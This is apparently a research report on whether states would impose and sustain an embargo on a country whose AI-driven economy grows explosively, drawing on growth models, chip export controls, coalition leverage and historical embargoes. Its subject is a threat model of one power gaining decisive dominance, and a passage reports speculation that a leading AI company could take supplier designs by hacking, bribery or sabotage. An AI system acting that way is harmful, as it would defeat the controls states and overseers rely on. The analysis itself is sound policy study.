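# Would other states impose and sustain an embargo on a country whose economy AI is making grow explosively?

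## What would the embargo be for?

An embargo is a government's ban on trade between its own firms and another country, covering all goods or only some. Governments mostly use embargoes to punish a state or to make it change a policy. A few people who write about artificial intelligence (AI) have suggested using one to hold back a country whose economy is growing so fast that it could leave every other state behind. Some economic models imply that the country furthest ahead in AI (the leader) could produce more than all other countries combined and then keep pulling away. It would still need machines, parts and raw materials from abroad, at least at first, and other countries, including its allies, could refuse to sell them. This report is about whether these outside states would refuse, and keep refusing.

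No economy is growing explosively as of December 2026, so the case is hypothetical. Much of the reasoning about it rests on simple models and historical analogies.

### Growth that feeds on itself

Tom Davidson set out the growth argument in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he calls speculative. Forethought, a research organisation that works on the consequences of advanced AI, published it. Davidson starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all other states. He asks whether a country could gain one by growth alone, without attacking anybody or breaking any international norm.

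Modern economies have doubled their output roughly every thirty years. Under this ordinary kind of growth, two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, and if both grew at the same rate it would still be about eight times as large in a century.

AI could change this by making it possible to expand labour quickly. A country today can turn its output into more factories within a few years, but it has no quick way to turn output into more workers. If AI and robots could do all the mental and physical work that people do, output would buy labour, the labour would make more output, and the growth rate itself would rise. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, found that this loop operated in the distant past, when rising output increased labour, capital and technology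 together for ten thousand years and growth sped up. Over the last 150 years, output per person in the richest countries has instead grown at a steady pace, and he thinks the fall in birth rates is part of the reason. Growth whose rate keeps rising is called superexponential. It is called explosive when the rate also goes far above anything in the historical record, and Davidson sets the threshold at 30% a year for the whole world.

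The Forethought essay uses this equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's initial output, Y(t) is its output after t years, and k is a constant for the strength of the feedback. The curve shows output when the growth rate at every moment equals k times current output. An economy twice as large therefore grows at twice the rate, and its growth rate keeps rising as it grows.

Suppose one closed economy is twice the size of another, and they start out growing at 4% and 2% a year respectively. The larger is 2.7 times the size of the smaller after ten years, six times after twenty, and twenty-six times after twenty-four. The formula gives the larger economy infinite output in year twenty-five, but physical limits would set in first. Davidson thinks those limits may be very far off, with output doubling in weeks.

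He also measures the lead in years. If two economies follow the same growth path, the leader stays a fixed number of years ahead. Suppose the leader's economy is 50% larger and both grow at 3% a year, which puts the leader about 14 years ahead. Once both economies double every two years, that 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large.

One aim of an embargo would be to delay the leader by about as long as it is ahead, while the outside states kept growing. Governments usually design sanctions to end if the target gives way on some policy. No obvious concession would end this embargo, because the states imposing it would object to the growth itself.

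### From countries to trading blocs

The equation treats each country as if it grew using only its own resources. But countries that trade draw on each other's machines, materials and ideas, so their growth depends on the size of the whole trading group. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off or the others cut it off, the countries producing the remaining three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson's example assumes that every country gets the AI technology at the same time, which favors the outside states. To outgrow the rest by itself, a country would first need more than half of world output.

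Davidson notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold around the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar rise relative to the rest of the world would take the United States to about 70%, or China to about two thirds. The analogy to a country leading in AI is weak, because by his own figures Britain's rise took four centuries and went from 1% to 8%, and a tiny share is much easier to multiply than a large one.

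A bloc of the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia would already produce just over half of world output, on Davidson's rounded figures, but losing any one of them would put it below half. Its members would also have reason to worry about each other, because if 51 people out of 100 can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can then leave the other 25 behind. Davidson doubts that this fear would stop a bloc with a shared ideology.

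The same threshold applies to an embargo. In the model, if the leader has less than half of world output and all other states cut it off while still trading with one another, they are the larger bloc and they win. Once the leader has more than half, an embargo slows its growth, but it still outgrows them.

That holds only if all output is interchangeable, and it isn't. No country can make everything its growth depends on. Chipmaking is the standard example. Its steps are spread across many countries, and one Dutch firm, ASML, builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. A product like this, with so few makers that one government can stop the supply, is called a chokepoint, though it is disputed whether ASML could refuse the leader in practice. Davidson accepts that a sudden end to trade would hurt. In his illustration, output falls to a third everywhere,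 the leader keeps its majority of world output, and a few weeks or months of fast growth repair the damage. He thinks the leader could threaten to do without trade and so get a trade deal that still let it outgrow the others.

The word "everywhere" matters a great deal. If a leader with 60% of world output and the outside states with 40% both shrink to a third of their former output, the leader still has 60%. If the leader shrinks to a third and the others lose only a quarter, its share drops to 40% and the outside states hold the majority. An embargo on chosen goods is meant to produce the second outcome, but the model doesn't show whether it would.

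Davidson's own main doubt is that technology spreads. Other countries can copy what the leader has to invent, as Japan and China did through much of the twentieth century. American firms would compete to sell their AI abroad, and to stop them the government would have to forbid sales that make the country richer. He concludes that a leader probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. If he is right, outside states may not need an embargo unless the leader starts withholding its technology. An embargo would also hurt them in one respect, because it would stop the trade that gives them technology to copy.

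A temporary lead could become permanent, which is one reason for other states not to wait and see. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. A country that used a few years of superiority to claim the rest of that energy would keep its advantage even after other countries had matched its technology.

### The assumption that nobody interferes

Davidson says plainly that he leaves out whether other countries would step in by military means. His leader meets no armed resistance.

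Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, makes the stronger claim that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world, provided that it had a good head start in AI (years would certainly be enough, and months might be) and that other countries neither attacked it nor placed a very strong embargo or blockade on it. He does not think the 50% threshold would protect anyone, because he does not think copying would keep pace with invention. If AI let the leader invent a hundred times faster than before, foreign engineers would still need months to take a new product apart, and by then it would be obsolete. Davidson replied that the engineers would have AI too, so copying would speed up along with inventing. They traced much of their disagreement to whether outside states would have AI nearly as good as the leader's during the months that count.

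Kokotajlo is also unsure that an embargo would stop such a country. He thinks it depends on how much industry and raw material a robot economy needs before it can expand by itself.

The case for an embargo also depends on how much the leader would gain by winning. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment objected to Davidson that the United States already has an economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's and still cannot dictate to it, because North Korea has nuclear weapons. Davidson answered that a country so far ahead economically would in time develop the technology to disarm its rivals. A government that agrees with Winter-Levy has less to fear from the leader's growth and less reason to pay for an embargo.

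### Embargoes, export controls, sanctions and blockades

The American ban on nearly all trade with Cuba, in force since 1962, is the best-known embargo. It binds American firms, but Canadian or Spanish firms can, in principle, keep trading with Cuba.

An export control is a licensing rule that limits the sale of listed goods or technology. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for the sale of advanced AI chips to China. When the government refuses the licences, the control becomes a narrow embargo. Davidson thinks these controls could be the beginning of an American-led bloc that outgrows authoritarian countries. They are the reverse of the embargo at issue here, because the leading country imposed them.

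"Sanctions" is a broad term that covers embargoes, export controls and measures that have little to do with goods. In 2022, for example, the United States, the European Union and their partners froze the reserves that Russia's central bank held with them. A state that imposes sanctions is called a sender.

A blockade uses force to stop ships or aircraft, including those of third states, from reaching a country. In the First World War, the British navy stopped neutral ships carrying goods to Germany. A country under embargo can still buy from anyone who has not joined the embargo. A blockade stops that trade too, but it risks war with the target and perhaps with the neutral states.

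This report asks whether governments would decide to impose an embargo on the leader and keep it up. Whether the embargo would work is a separate question, which depends on stockpiles, substitutes, and how fast the leader's AI could find a way round a missing part. It matters here because it affects those decisions. A cabinet is unlikely to give up a valuable market for a measure that its advisers expect to fail, and a firm that expects the embargo to leak has a strong incentive to profit by evading it.

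### Where things stand in late 2026

The United States leads in AI and China is its nearest rival. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, reports more than $470 billion of private American investment in AI between 2013 and 2024, against roughly $50 billion in the European Union. The Council has an interest in this result, since the paper states that the administration aims for American dominance in AI. The paper also considers whether AI will bring a second "Great Divergence" like the one that separated the industrialising countries from the rest.

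Growth figures show a boom in building AI but no explosive growth. American output grew at an annualised 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, after 2.2% in the second, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). The government had first estimated 3.4% and raised the figure partly because of AI construction and software. Wall Street forecasters expect growth of 2.6% for 2026 as a whole and between 1.9% and 2.5% for 2027, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* (2026). The world economy was growing at an annualised 3.7% in October, according to a Bloomberg Economics estimate reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI助力全球经济跑赢趋势，风险向明年聚集* (2026). The periods differ, but these figures don't look like those of a leading country outgrowing the rest.

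The United States, which leads in AI, buys from abroad. Net exports held back American growth in the third quarter because imports of computer chips and other AI goods surged, according to Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026). Some of the sellers are doing better than the buyer. Singapore expects growth of around 6% for 2026, mostly because of demand for AI-related goods, according to The Business Times' *Economists raise Singapore’s 2026 growth forecasts to 6.1% after stronger Q3 revision* (2026).

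Forecasts of how much AI will raise output differ widely. The studies that the Council of Economic Advisers collected range from the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate of a gain of about 1% in American output over ten years to an estimate of 20 to 45%. Even a 45% gain over a decade adds less than four percentage points a year to growth. The outlier is a 2001 model by Robin Hanson in which machines can do every human task and the economy grows by 45% a year.

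For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI specialists, skilled forecasters and the public about American economic growth. The median forecast in every group was 2.5% a year. If AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, the economists expected growth of 3.5% by 2050, with a range of 1% to 7%. They gave that scenario a 14% chance. Their reasons for caution included slow adoption and shortages of energy and chips, and several noted that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. The survey closed in February 2026, before that year's later advances in AI. The timing may matter less than it seems, because the experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive.

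The economists Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI's abilities to go on exploding, but in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* they call growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" within ten to fifteen years and suggest 4 to 5% instead. They also list predictions from people close to the AI companies, and whether an embargo is worth discussing depends on the difference between the two sets of forecasts. The United States starts from a quarter of world output, so it would have to triple in size relative to everyone else to reach half. The figures below show how long that would take if the rest of the world grows at 3% a year and none of the US gains spill over.

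| American growth per year | Who expects it | Years until half of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | Median economist, if AI progress is rapid (Karger and colleagues) | about 230 |
| 5% | Top of the range that Moll and Imas suggest | 57 |
| 10–15% | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 17 to 10 |
| 30% | Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher | just under 5 |
| 100% | Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic | under 2 |

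If the economists' growth estimates are right, no politician alive today will have to decide whether to impose an embargo. If the country's economy instead grew 30% a year, other states would have less time to notice the danger, agree on a response and enforce it than many governments take to negotiate an ordinary trade agreement.

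## How many states would have to join, and how early?

Davidson's threshold is a share of world output, so it doesn't determine how many states an embargo needs. That number depends on what the outside states withhold. One government's refusal to sell might be enough for a few products, but for most products nearly every seller would have to refuse.

### One refusal or nearly all of them

ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines come closest to a product that one government could embargo alone. They use light with a wavelength of only 13.5 nanometres, and Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* explains why no other firm makes them. They cost tens of billions of dollars to develop. The light source has more than 450,000 parts and fires a laser at droplets of tin tens of thousands of times a second, heating them to 220,000 degrees Celsius. Engineers can learn some of the maintenance only by doing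 it, so ASML sends people out with the machines. The most-discussed alternative stamps patterns onto silicon, but Canon has invested in it for a long time and still has no stamp that lasts.

ASML's older immersion machines, which use 193-nanometre light, have one competitor, Nikon of Japan. Stopping the supply of these machines would therefore take two governments, the Dutch and the Japanese. The rest of the European Union would not have to agree, because each member state decides on its own export controls (Casteels 2026, *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*).

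Copper is different because many countries sell it and buyers hardly care which one it came from. If most of these countries refuse to sell to the leader, the others can export their own copper to the leader and import copper for their own use from the states that refused.

Economists call the ASML case "best shot", because the largest single contribution decides the result, and the copper case "weakest link", because the smallest one does. The distinction affects free riding, which means benefiting from others' effort without contributing. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected the most free riding under best shot and the least under weakest link, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. If the Dutch and Japanese governments, for example, each control a product that the leader can't replace, each would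 rather the other used its veto and faced the retaliation. A copper exporter that wants the embargo to work has to join it, because its own sales would defeat the embargo.

That favors a broad embargo, but only among states that want it to succeed. An exporter loses nothing by selling if it doesn't fear the leader, or if it expects another exporter to sell anyway. With forty exporters, it would be surprising if none fell into either group.

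If the United States were the leader, the Dutch government could not cut off its supply of new chips by refusing only American buyers. ASML's largest customer is TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes chips for American companies such as Nvidia and Apple. The United States could go on importing chips that TSMC had printed on new ASML machines unless the Dutch refused Taiwan as well or Taiwan stopped selling the chips. The machines that chipmakers already own would also keep printing for as long as spare parts lasted and engineers could service them. A Dutch refusal would therefore stop the leader's chip supply from growing at first, and reduce it only later. That would still matter a lot if the leader's growth depended on having several times as many chips each year.

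### What one remaining supplier is worth

Between one seller and many there are goods that a coalition controls almost completely. In Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, the key quantity is the loss to a country that loses access to the goods a coalition controls. One part of that loss is the rise in the price of imports:

price after the cut-off ÷ price before = (1 / (1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1))

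Here ω is the share of the country's foreign supply that the coalition controls. The elasticity σ measures how easily a buyer can replace one country's version of a good with another's. "Price" means the cost of getting the same use out of foreign supply, including the cost of making do with poorer substitutes. The paper uses σ = 6 for goods and most services, and σ = 1.78 for financial services, which are hard to replace. These values give the following results.

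| Share of foreign supply that the coalition controls | Price multiple, easily replaced (σ = 6) | Price multiple, hard to replace (σ = 1.78) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 19 |
| 95% | 1.8 | 47 |
| 99% | 2.5 | about 370 |

For a hard-to-replace input, cutting off the first half of the supply multiplies the price by 2.4. Going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by another 19. The last suppliers to join therefore add far more to the embargo's effect than the first, and can ask for far more in return. Leverage also falls quickly if a supplier stays out. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) says that a rival supplier with a tenth of the market is enough for a medium-sized economy to withstand much of the pressure. Its example is Russia, which developed its own payment system after 2014 and connected to Chinese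 ones. The paper says this helps explain why the financial sanctions of 2022 had less effect than many expected.

But the model assumes that the target is small enough to buy as much as it likes from the remaining sellers without driving up their prices. A leader with half of world output couldn't do that. If it had been buying half of the world's supply of some part, the remaining 10% of supply could cover at most a fifth of its needs. For some months at least, a coalition with 90% of supply would therefore have more power over the leader than the formula implies.

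How long that lasts depends on how fast the remaining seller can expand. The leader could pay almost any price and lend its own AI and robots to build the new factories. The calculation also covers the medium run, when firms have had time to find substitutes, and leaves out the first weeks, when a missing part can stop a whole production line. So the formula probably understates an embargo's initial effect, and it may well overstate the effect that remains after the leader has spent a year building alternatives.

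### Who would have to refuse

Clayton and colleagues used 2019 data to estimate how much harm the United States and China could each do with their partners' help. The American coalition consists of the United States, the euro area, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland and several other European countries. The Chinese coalition consists of China, Russia, Belarus, Syria and Iran.

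If the United States is the leader, the states that would have to embargo it are mostly the other members of its own coalition. They make the chipmaking machines, the advanced chips and much of the other specialised equipment. Nearly all are American treaty allies, and Taiwan relies on American weapons and the hope of American help. China is the main exception. It dominates the supply of rare earths, which are used in magnets and electronics, and could withhold them from an American leader without asking any ally. It might therefore be the one state both able and willing to impose an effective embargo on its own.

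If China leads, the same countries would have to join the embargo, but the United States would be on their side and could organise them. Part of the embargo is already in place, since no EUV machine may go to China. Cutting off ordinary goods would be harder. China makes a large share of its own manufactures, and it buys iron ore from Australia and Brazil and oil from Russia and the Gulf states. Australia might join an American-led embargo. Russia almost certainly wouldn't, and the rest would have to decide whether they feared China enough to give up one of their largest customers.

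Clayton and colleagues estimate that a cut-off by the American coalition would hurt China least of the thirteen target countries they chart. Large countries with broad industries can replace more of what they lose with their own production. But the estimate puts all goods and non-financial services in one group, so it would not capture the effect of losing a single indispensable machine.

The coalition's strongest instrument in these estimates is finance, where it often controls 80 or 90% of foreign supply. The United States is at the centre of the financial system, so the outside states could not use finance against it in the same way if it were the country growing explosively. They would have to rely on withholding goods.

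### The American veto over Dutch machines

An American leader also has a legal and industrial hold over its most important supplier. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US government can require a licence for goods that a foreign firm makes abroad and sells to another foreign country, if American technology or software played a part in making them. The version for chipmaking equipment is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). It covers a machine on its list if any of these is true:

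- the machine is a direct product of certain American technology or software;
- it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product;
- it contains a part that comes from such a factory.

The last condition is very broad. Almost any modern machine contains a chip, and American tools are so common in chip factories that the Bureau tells exporters to presume any chip was made with at least one of them. A Dutch machine that contains one ordinary chip can therefore fall under American law.

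The rule applies to sales to Macau and a group of countries that includes China, and to deals involving certain listed companies. It mostly exempts exports from a list of countries that belong to international export-control agreements, and from countries with equivalent controls of their own. This gives governments a reason to copy the American controls, since doing so can exempt their firms from the rule. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress in July 2026, would increase the pressure to do so. According to Casteels, it would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to align their controls. If they didn't, it would extend the rule to any machine with a single American component.

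This means fewer governments have to agree to an embargo on China. The US government can forbid sales by foreign firms even if their own governments would have allowed them. A later section covers how far those governments have gone along with this.

The rule can't force anybody to sell. If the United States were the leader and the Dutch government refused to supply it, the US government would have to make some other threat. It could threaten to stop ASML from building EUV machines for anyone. ASML builds the light source for these machines in San Diego, in a division formed from the American firm Cymer. According to Dylan, it makes the machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. Its largest research site outside Europe is in Connecticut.

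Dylan, who used to lead policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials about the talks of 2022 to 2024, in which the United States wanted ASML to sell fewer of its older machines to China. The United States could have imposed the direct product rule from the start, and one American official called the rule a "pistol on the table". The American officials gave several reasons for holding back, above all the value they put on alliances, but none of them mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation. Dylan concludes that a middle-sized power has real leverage only if the larger power can't easily replace the product, losing it would hurt the larger power more than withholding it hurts the smaller one, and the smaller one can withstand escalation for as long as it matters.

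These interviews are good evidence about a trade dispute between allies, but weaker evidence about an embargo on a leader whose growth threatened everyone else. The Dutch were trying to protect a company's sales. A Dutch government that expected the Netherlands to become powerless might accept losses that its predecessors wouldn't consider. The third condition also has a time limit, so the Netherlands would not have to win a long economic war if a year's delay were enough. But it is a small country that would be risking retaliation from its main military protector, and nothing in the talks suggests that it would want to do this.

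If production of new EUV machines stopped, both the leader and the outside states would lose their fastest way of adding computing power. That might suit the outside states if they cared only about slowing the leader, but they also need to catch up.

### Could the leader go round ASML?

Davidson and Kokotajlo debated who would get the profits if a fictional American company, OpenBrain, reached superintelligent AI about six months before anyone else. Neither was considering an embargo, but whether one would work depends on the same facts.

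Davidson thinks ASML would be in a strong bargaining position. The leading company would do much better by working with ASML than by starting from nothing. If the leading company demanded too much, ASML could wait six months and deal with the runner-up, which would regain some of the ground it had lost.

Kokotajlo thinks that OpenBrain would find a way round ASML. It could break into ASML's computers and take the designs, or buy ASML outright. It could outbid ASML for its suppliers and then build its own machines in less than six months. It could trick, lobby or bribe the people in charge. He adds that ASML is about the best example of a supplier with power over an AI company. Robots, factories and raw materials come from many sellers, who would find it much harder to act together.

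Davidson replied that the designs are hard to steal, because firms like ASML keep important data on machines with no internet connection and in their engineers' heads. He thinks going to the suppliers would take many months, because ASML built up its factories from years of their output. ASML has 5,100 suppliers, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. A few matter more than the rest, among them the German firm Zeiss, the only maker of the mirrors in an EUV machine. The German government could refuse as well.

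He conceded two points. The better the leader's AI is at strategy and persuasion, the less a supplier will gain from any negotiation. And if the leader could keep everyone else from building comparable AI for years, for example by sabotage, there would be no runner-up to wait for. He said this was probably Kokotajlo's strongest argument.

A government ban would make some of Kokotajlo's routes harder. The Dutch cabinet could block a takeover and forbid Dutch suppliers to deal with the leader. The leader could still use theft and bribery, or pay suppliers in other countries.

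But a bigger problem with the waiting strategy is that if the United States leads, the runner-up is China, and ASML can't sell EUV machines to China. The Dutch government doesn't license those sales, and the United States could stop them anyway by withholding the light source. ASML could still sell to chipmakers in Europe, Japan or South Korea if the United States allowed it, but those places are further behind in AI.

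If China leads, Davidson's argument is much stronger, because the runner-up is the United States, which already gets ASML's machines directly and through TSMC. ASML already sells no EUV machines to China, so joining an embargo would mean giving up its sales of older machines there.

### An example with a clock

In this illustrative example, which uses round numbers not drawn from data, the leader has an output of 60 and the outside states together have 40. Growth follows the equation from the first section, with k = 0.005 a year, so the leader starts out growing at 30% a year (0.005 × 60) and the others at 20%. Without an embargo, the leader's share of world output rises from 60% to 69% after two years and 86% after three.

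Suppose an embargo halves the leader's k and costs the outside states nothing. In this model, whichever side grows faster on the day the embargo takes effect keeps growing faster. Halving k makes the leader grow more slowly than the outside states only if it is less than twice their size that day, and it reaches twice their size after 20 months, at 120 against 60. The outside states therefore eventually overtake the leader if the embargo starts in month 19, but never do if it starts in month 21.

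The outside states would also have to sustain the embargo for a long time. They would need 20 months to grow from 40 to 60, so the leader starts 20 months ahead (this matches the length of the window only by coincidence). If the embargo halves the leader's growth rate, the lead shrinks by one month for every two that the embargo lasts, so the outside states need 40 months to catch up, whenever they begin. If they give up after a year because the leader has found substitutes, they will have delayed the leader by six months, and it will then pull away again.

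An embargo would also slow growth in the states that impose it. If it cuts the outside states' own k by a fifth, they can catch up only if the leader is less than 1.6 times their size when the embargo starts. The leader begins at 1.5 times their size and passes 1.6 in under seven months. Even if the embargo starts on the first day, the outside states grow at first by 16% a year against the leader's 15%, and they need more than five and a half years to draw level.

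The table shows how the window changes with the assumptions. Each row after the first changes one thing about the costless embargo.

| Assumption | Latest start that still works |
|---|---|
| Leader's k halves, no cost to the outside states | 20 months |
| The outside states lose a fifth of their own k | under 7 months |
| Stockpiles keep the leader supplied for a year | 8 months |
| The leader's k falls by a third or less | never works |
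| States with a sixth of outside output side with the leader | never works |
| Both economies grow at a fifth of the speed (6% and 4%) | a little over 8 years |
| The growth rate rises with the square root of output, from the same 30% for the leader | a little over 5 years |

The row about states that side with the leader is the most relevant to how many have to join. If those states hold 6.7 of the outside states' 40, or about a sixth, and trade with the leader, its bloc is twice as large as what remains and the window closes on the first day. The European Union has a larger share than that, about a fifth of output outside the United States today on Davidson's figures. The calculation also favors the embargo, because it assumes that the leader's k still halves when those states are selling to it.

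The outside states have more time in the last two rows. In the main example they have to decide quickly because the growth rate rises in proportion to output. If this feedback is weaker, the leader pulls away more slowly and the outside states have years to decide. Nobody knows how strong the feedback would be, and the example doesn't help estimate it.

The setup is also flawed, because the equation has each side grow from its own output alone, as if they weren't trading before the embargo, but then accounts for trade by having the embargo lower k. If the two sides had been pooling their goods and ideas, the outside states would have shared in the leader's growth, and the gap would widen more slowly or not at all. Davidson expects a good deal of this sharing unless the leader works to prevent it, and in that case 20 months is too short. But 20 months is too long if the leader's AI gets better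 at replacing foreign parts as the economy grows, because an embargo that halves k in the first month might lower it by only a tenth by the twentieth.

The exact number of months therefore means very little. Under most changes to the inputs, though, a delay still hurts the outside states more than it seems to at the time, because the embargo has to be more severe the larger the leader's economy grows.

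### Acting before anyone is sure

Outside states have the most leverage at the beginning, when the leader still needs foreign machines because its factories can't yet make their own. Davidson reckons that outside states would win comfortably today if they cut the United States off and stuck together, but they have no good reason to do so. American growth so far looks like a boom, and most economists expect it to remain one or fade.

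The longer other states wait to impose an embargo, the stronger the evidence for it becomes, but the less it can achieve. Two or three years into explosive growth, no state would need convincing. By then, the leading country's economy might be several times the size of the others, and its AI might be able to design a substitute for whatever they withheld.

The arithmetic makes this look a little easier than it would be, because it starts when the leader already has 60% of world output and is growing at 30% a year. Governments would know by then that something extraordinary was happening, but they would still disagree about whether it would last. In a window of under seven months, they would see about two quarterly growth figures, which are subject to revision.

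I would guess that most governments would wait rather than join an embargo early. A government that joins early and turns out to be wrong has broken with its most important trading partner for nothing, and its voters will see the damage straight away. If waiting turns out to be the mistake, the country may lose its independence, but so will everyone else, which makes the blame easier to share.

The drawback of threatening an embargo early is that it gives the leader time to prepare. Clayton and colleagues found in company reports and calls with investors that Chinese firms responded to American chip controls by spending more on their own research. Given the formula above, the leader wouldn't have to replace all of its foreign suppliers to weaken the threat. A second source for the few parts it can't do without might be enough.

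Better warning would help somewhat. Orders for machines come well before the growth they make possible, and the suppliers see those orders first. ASML had a backlog of €38.8 billion when it reported its results for 2025, more than its total sales for the year. But a full order book looks much the same whether the customers are about to transform the economy or are building too many data centres.

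A narrow export ban is the easiest measure to try early. If the Dutch government withheld EUV machines for six months, it would do less damage than a general embargo and could reverse the decision if growth slowed. But it would be acting alone, against an ally, on evidence that most economists would dispute.

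## What would an embargo cost the states that impose it?

If the Dutch government banned the sale of EUV machines for six months, ASML and its suppliers would bear most of the cost. A broad embargo that lasted for years would hurt many more people. Exporters would lose the embargoed country as a customer, and buyers would lose its exports. The embargoed country would probably retaliate. Outside states could also lose access to its AI and the growth it would have brought them.

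Economists have measured the cost of lost trade in a few cases. Nobody has a good estimate of what retaliation by an explosively growing country would cost, and losing access to its AI would have no close precedent.

### Fourteen months without trade

In December 1807 the United States imposed an embargo on almost every country. The British navy was seizing American ships and sailors during its war with France, and President Thomas Jefferson wanted to keep them out of its reach and put pressure on Britain. At his request, Congress forbade American ships to sail to foreign ports and foreign ships to load cargo in American ones.

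Irwin (2005), in *The Welfare Cost of Autarky*, used monthly prices to work out what the embargo cost the United States. (Autarky means having no foreign trade.) Planters and millers who could no longer export had to sell at home, and the wholesale prices of cotton, flour, tobacco and rice fell by about 27% in the first six months. Import prices rose later, because Congress let ships already abroad return with cargo. By March 1809 imported goods cost about a third more than before the embargo.

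Irwin then revalued the trade of 1807 at these new prices. The imports would have cost Americans $113 million, while the exports and shipping services that paid for them would have earned $66 million. The $47 million gap overstates the loss, because some trade went on and people found substitutes. Irwin therefore subtracted $7.7 million for customs duties on goods that still arrived, $1.5 million for net transfers from abroad, and $2.3 million each for substitution by producers and by consumers. That leaves a loss of $33 million, or 4.9% of national output.

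The allowances for switching are guesses, but they have little effect on the estimate. Generous allowances lower the cost to 4.2%, and leaving them out raises it to 5.5%. The method may matter more, since an earlier draft of Irwin (2001) put the cost at 8%.

So the country lost about 5% of its output by giving up most of a trade that had earned about 13%. People who could no longer trade still worked, and some made goods the country had previously imported. Other estimates of the loss from closing a country's borders are similar. *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade* (Bernhofen and Brown, 2005) studied Japan's opening to world trade in the 1850s and found that trade was worth at most 8 to 9% of its output. For the United States today, the economists Arnaud Costinot and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare put the figure at 2 to 8%, according to the World Economic Forum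 (2018).

An embargo on the leader alone would let the other states keep trading with one another, so it should cost them less than closing their borders to all trade. The United States can make most things for itself, but the Netherlands or Singapore would lose a much larger share of output than it would. A leader with half of world output would also be a bigger trading partner than any country is now.

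Jefferson's embargo lasted fourteen months, whereas the outside states in the previous section's worked example needed at least forty months. House of Representatives votes collected by Irwin show how support for Jefferson's embargo collapsed.

| Region | To impose the embargo, December 1807 (for–against) | To keep it, February 1809 (for–against) |
|---|---|---|
| New England | 19–15 | 1–28 |
| Mid-Atlantic | 27–16 | 10–33 |
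| South | 28–12 | 18–18 |
| West | 8–2 | 4–3 |
| All | 82–45 | 33–82 |

New England's merchants objected loudest, and there was talk of secession. Southern members of Congress split evenly over the embargo, even though the South grew the main export crops. Irwin mentions three possible reasons: southern crops kept well in storage, southerners hated Britain, and a suspension of the bankruptcy laws protected debtors. A government that wanted to sustain an embargo could protect debtors in the same way. Some people gained, including Philadelphia's makers of carpets, glass and soap, and its lawyers, who handled many shipping disputes, but they were too few to save the policy.

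Britain didn't change its policy in response to the American embargo, so by 1809 the United States had borne losses for more than a year and gained nothing. Outside states today might be more patient than Congress was if they could see the leader's growth slowing.

### Customers that ASML couldn't replace

ASML can sell an EUV machine only to the few firms that make advanced chips, whereas a cotton planter under the American embargo of 1808 could at least sell his crop at home for less. According to its annual report for 2024, ASML made about 36% of its sales in China, 23% in South Korea, 16% in the United States, 15% in Taiwan and the remaining tenth or so in the rest of the world.

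On those figures, a complete ban would cost ASML more than a third of its revenue if China led, all of it from older machines and servicing. If the United States led, the Dutch would also have to refuse Taiwan, for the reasons in the previous section, and the two countries together accounted for 31% of revenue. Shareholders would bear the loss first, followed by workers around ASML's headquarters in Veldhoven, suppliers such as Zeiss in Germany, and the Dutch tax office.

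The loss might come more slowly than those shares suggest. ASML had more orders at the end of 2025 than it could fill in a year, so if it refused one customer, it could move others up the queue. In a boom, a narrow export ban, such as one on EUV machines, may cost the seller little for the first few months, as long as other customers want the same machines. The Dutch government would still have trouble convincing ASML's investors of this.

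### German industry without Russian gas

A state that only bans exports to the leading country can still import from it, at least until that country retaliates. A full embargo stops imports as well, and the damage then depends on whether buyers can find substitutes. Germans debated in 2022 whether they could replace Russian energy.

Before the invasion of Ukraine, Russia supplied more than half of Germany's imported gas. In March 2022 the economist Rüdiger Bachmann and eight colleagues estimated that an immediate stop to Russian energy imports would lower German output by 0.5% to 3%. Industry leaders expected much worse, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on such models.

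They disagreed about how easily the economy could find substitutes for gas. If every factory needed gas in a fixed proportion, a country that lost 30% of its gas could lose 30% of its industrial output, and the firms that bought from those factories would stop too. Bachmann and his colleagues assumed a little flexibility. Power stations could burn coal, households could turn down the heating, and a chemical company could import ammonia when it became too expensive to make. Even a little substitution greatly reduces the loss, because the least valuable uses of gas are cut first.

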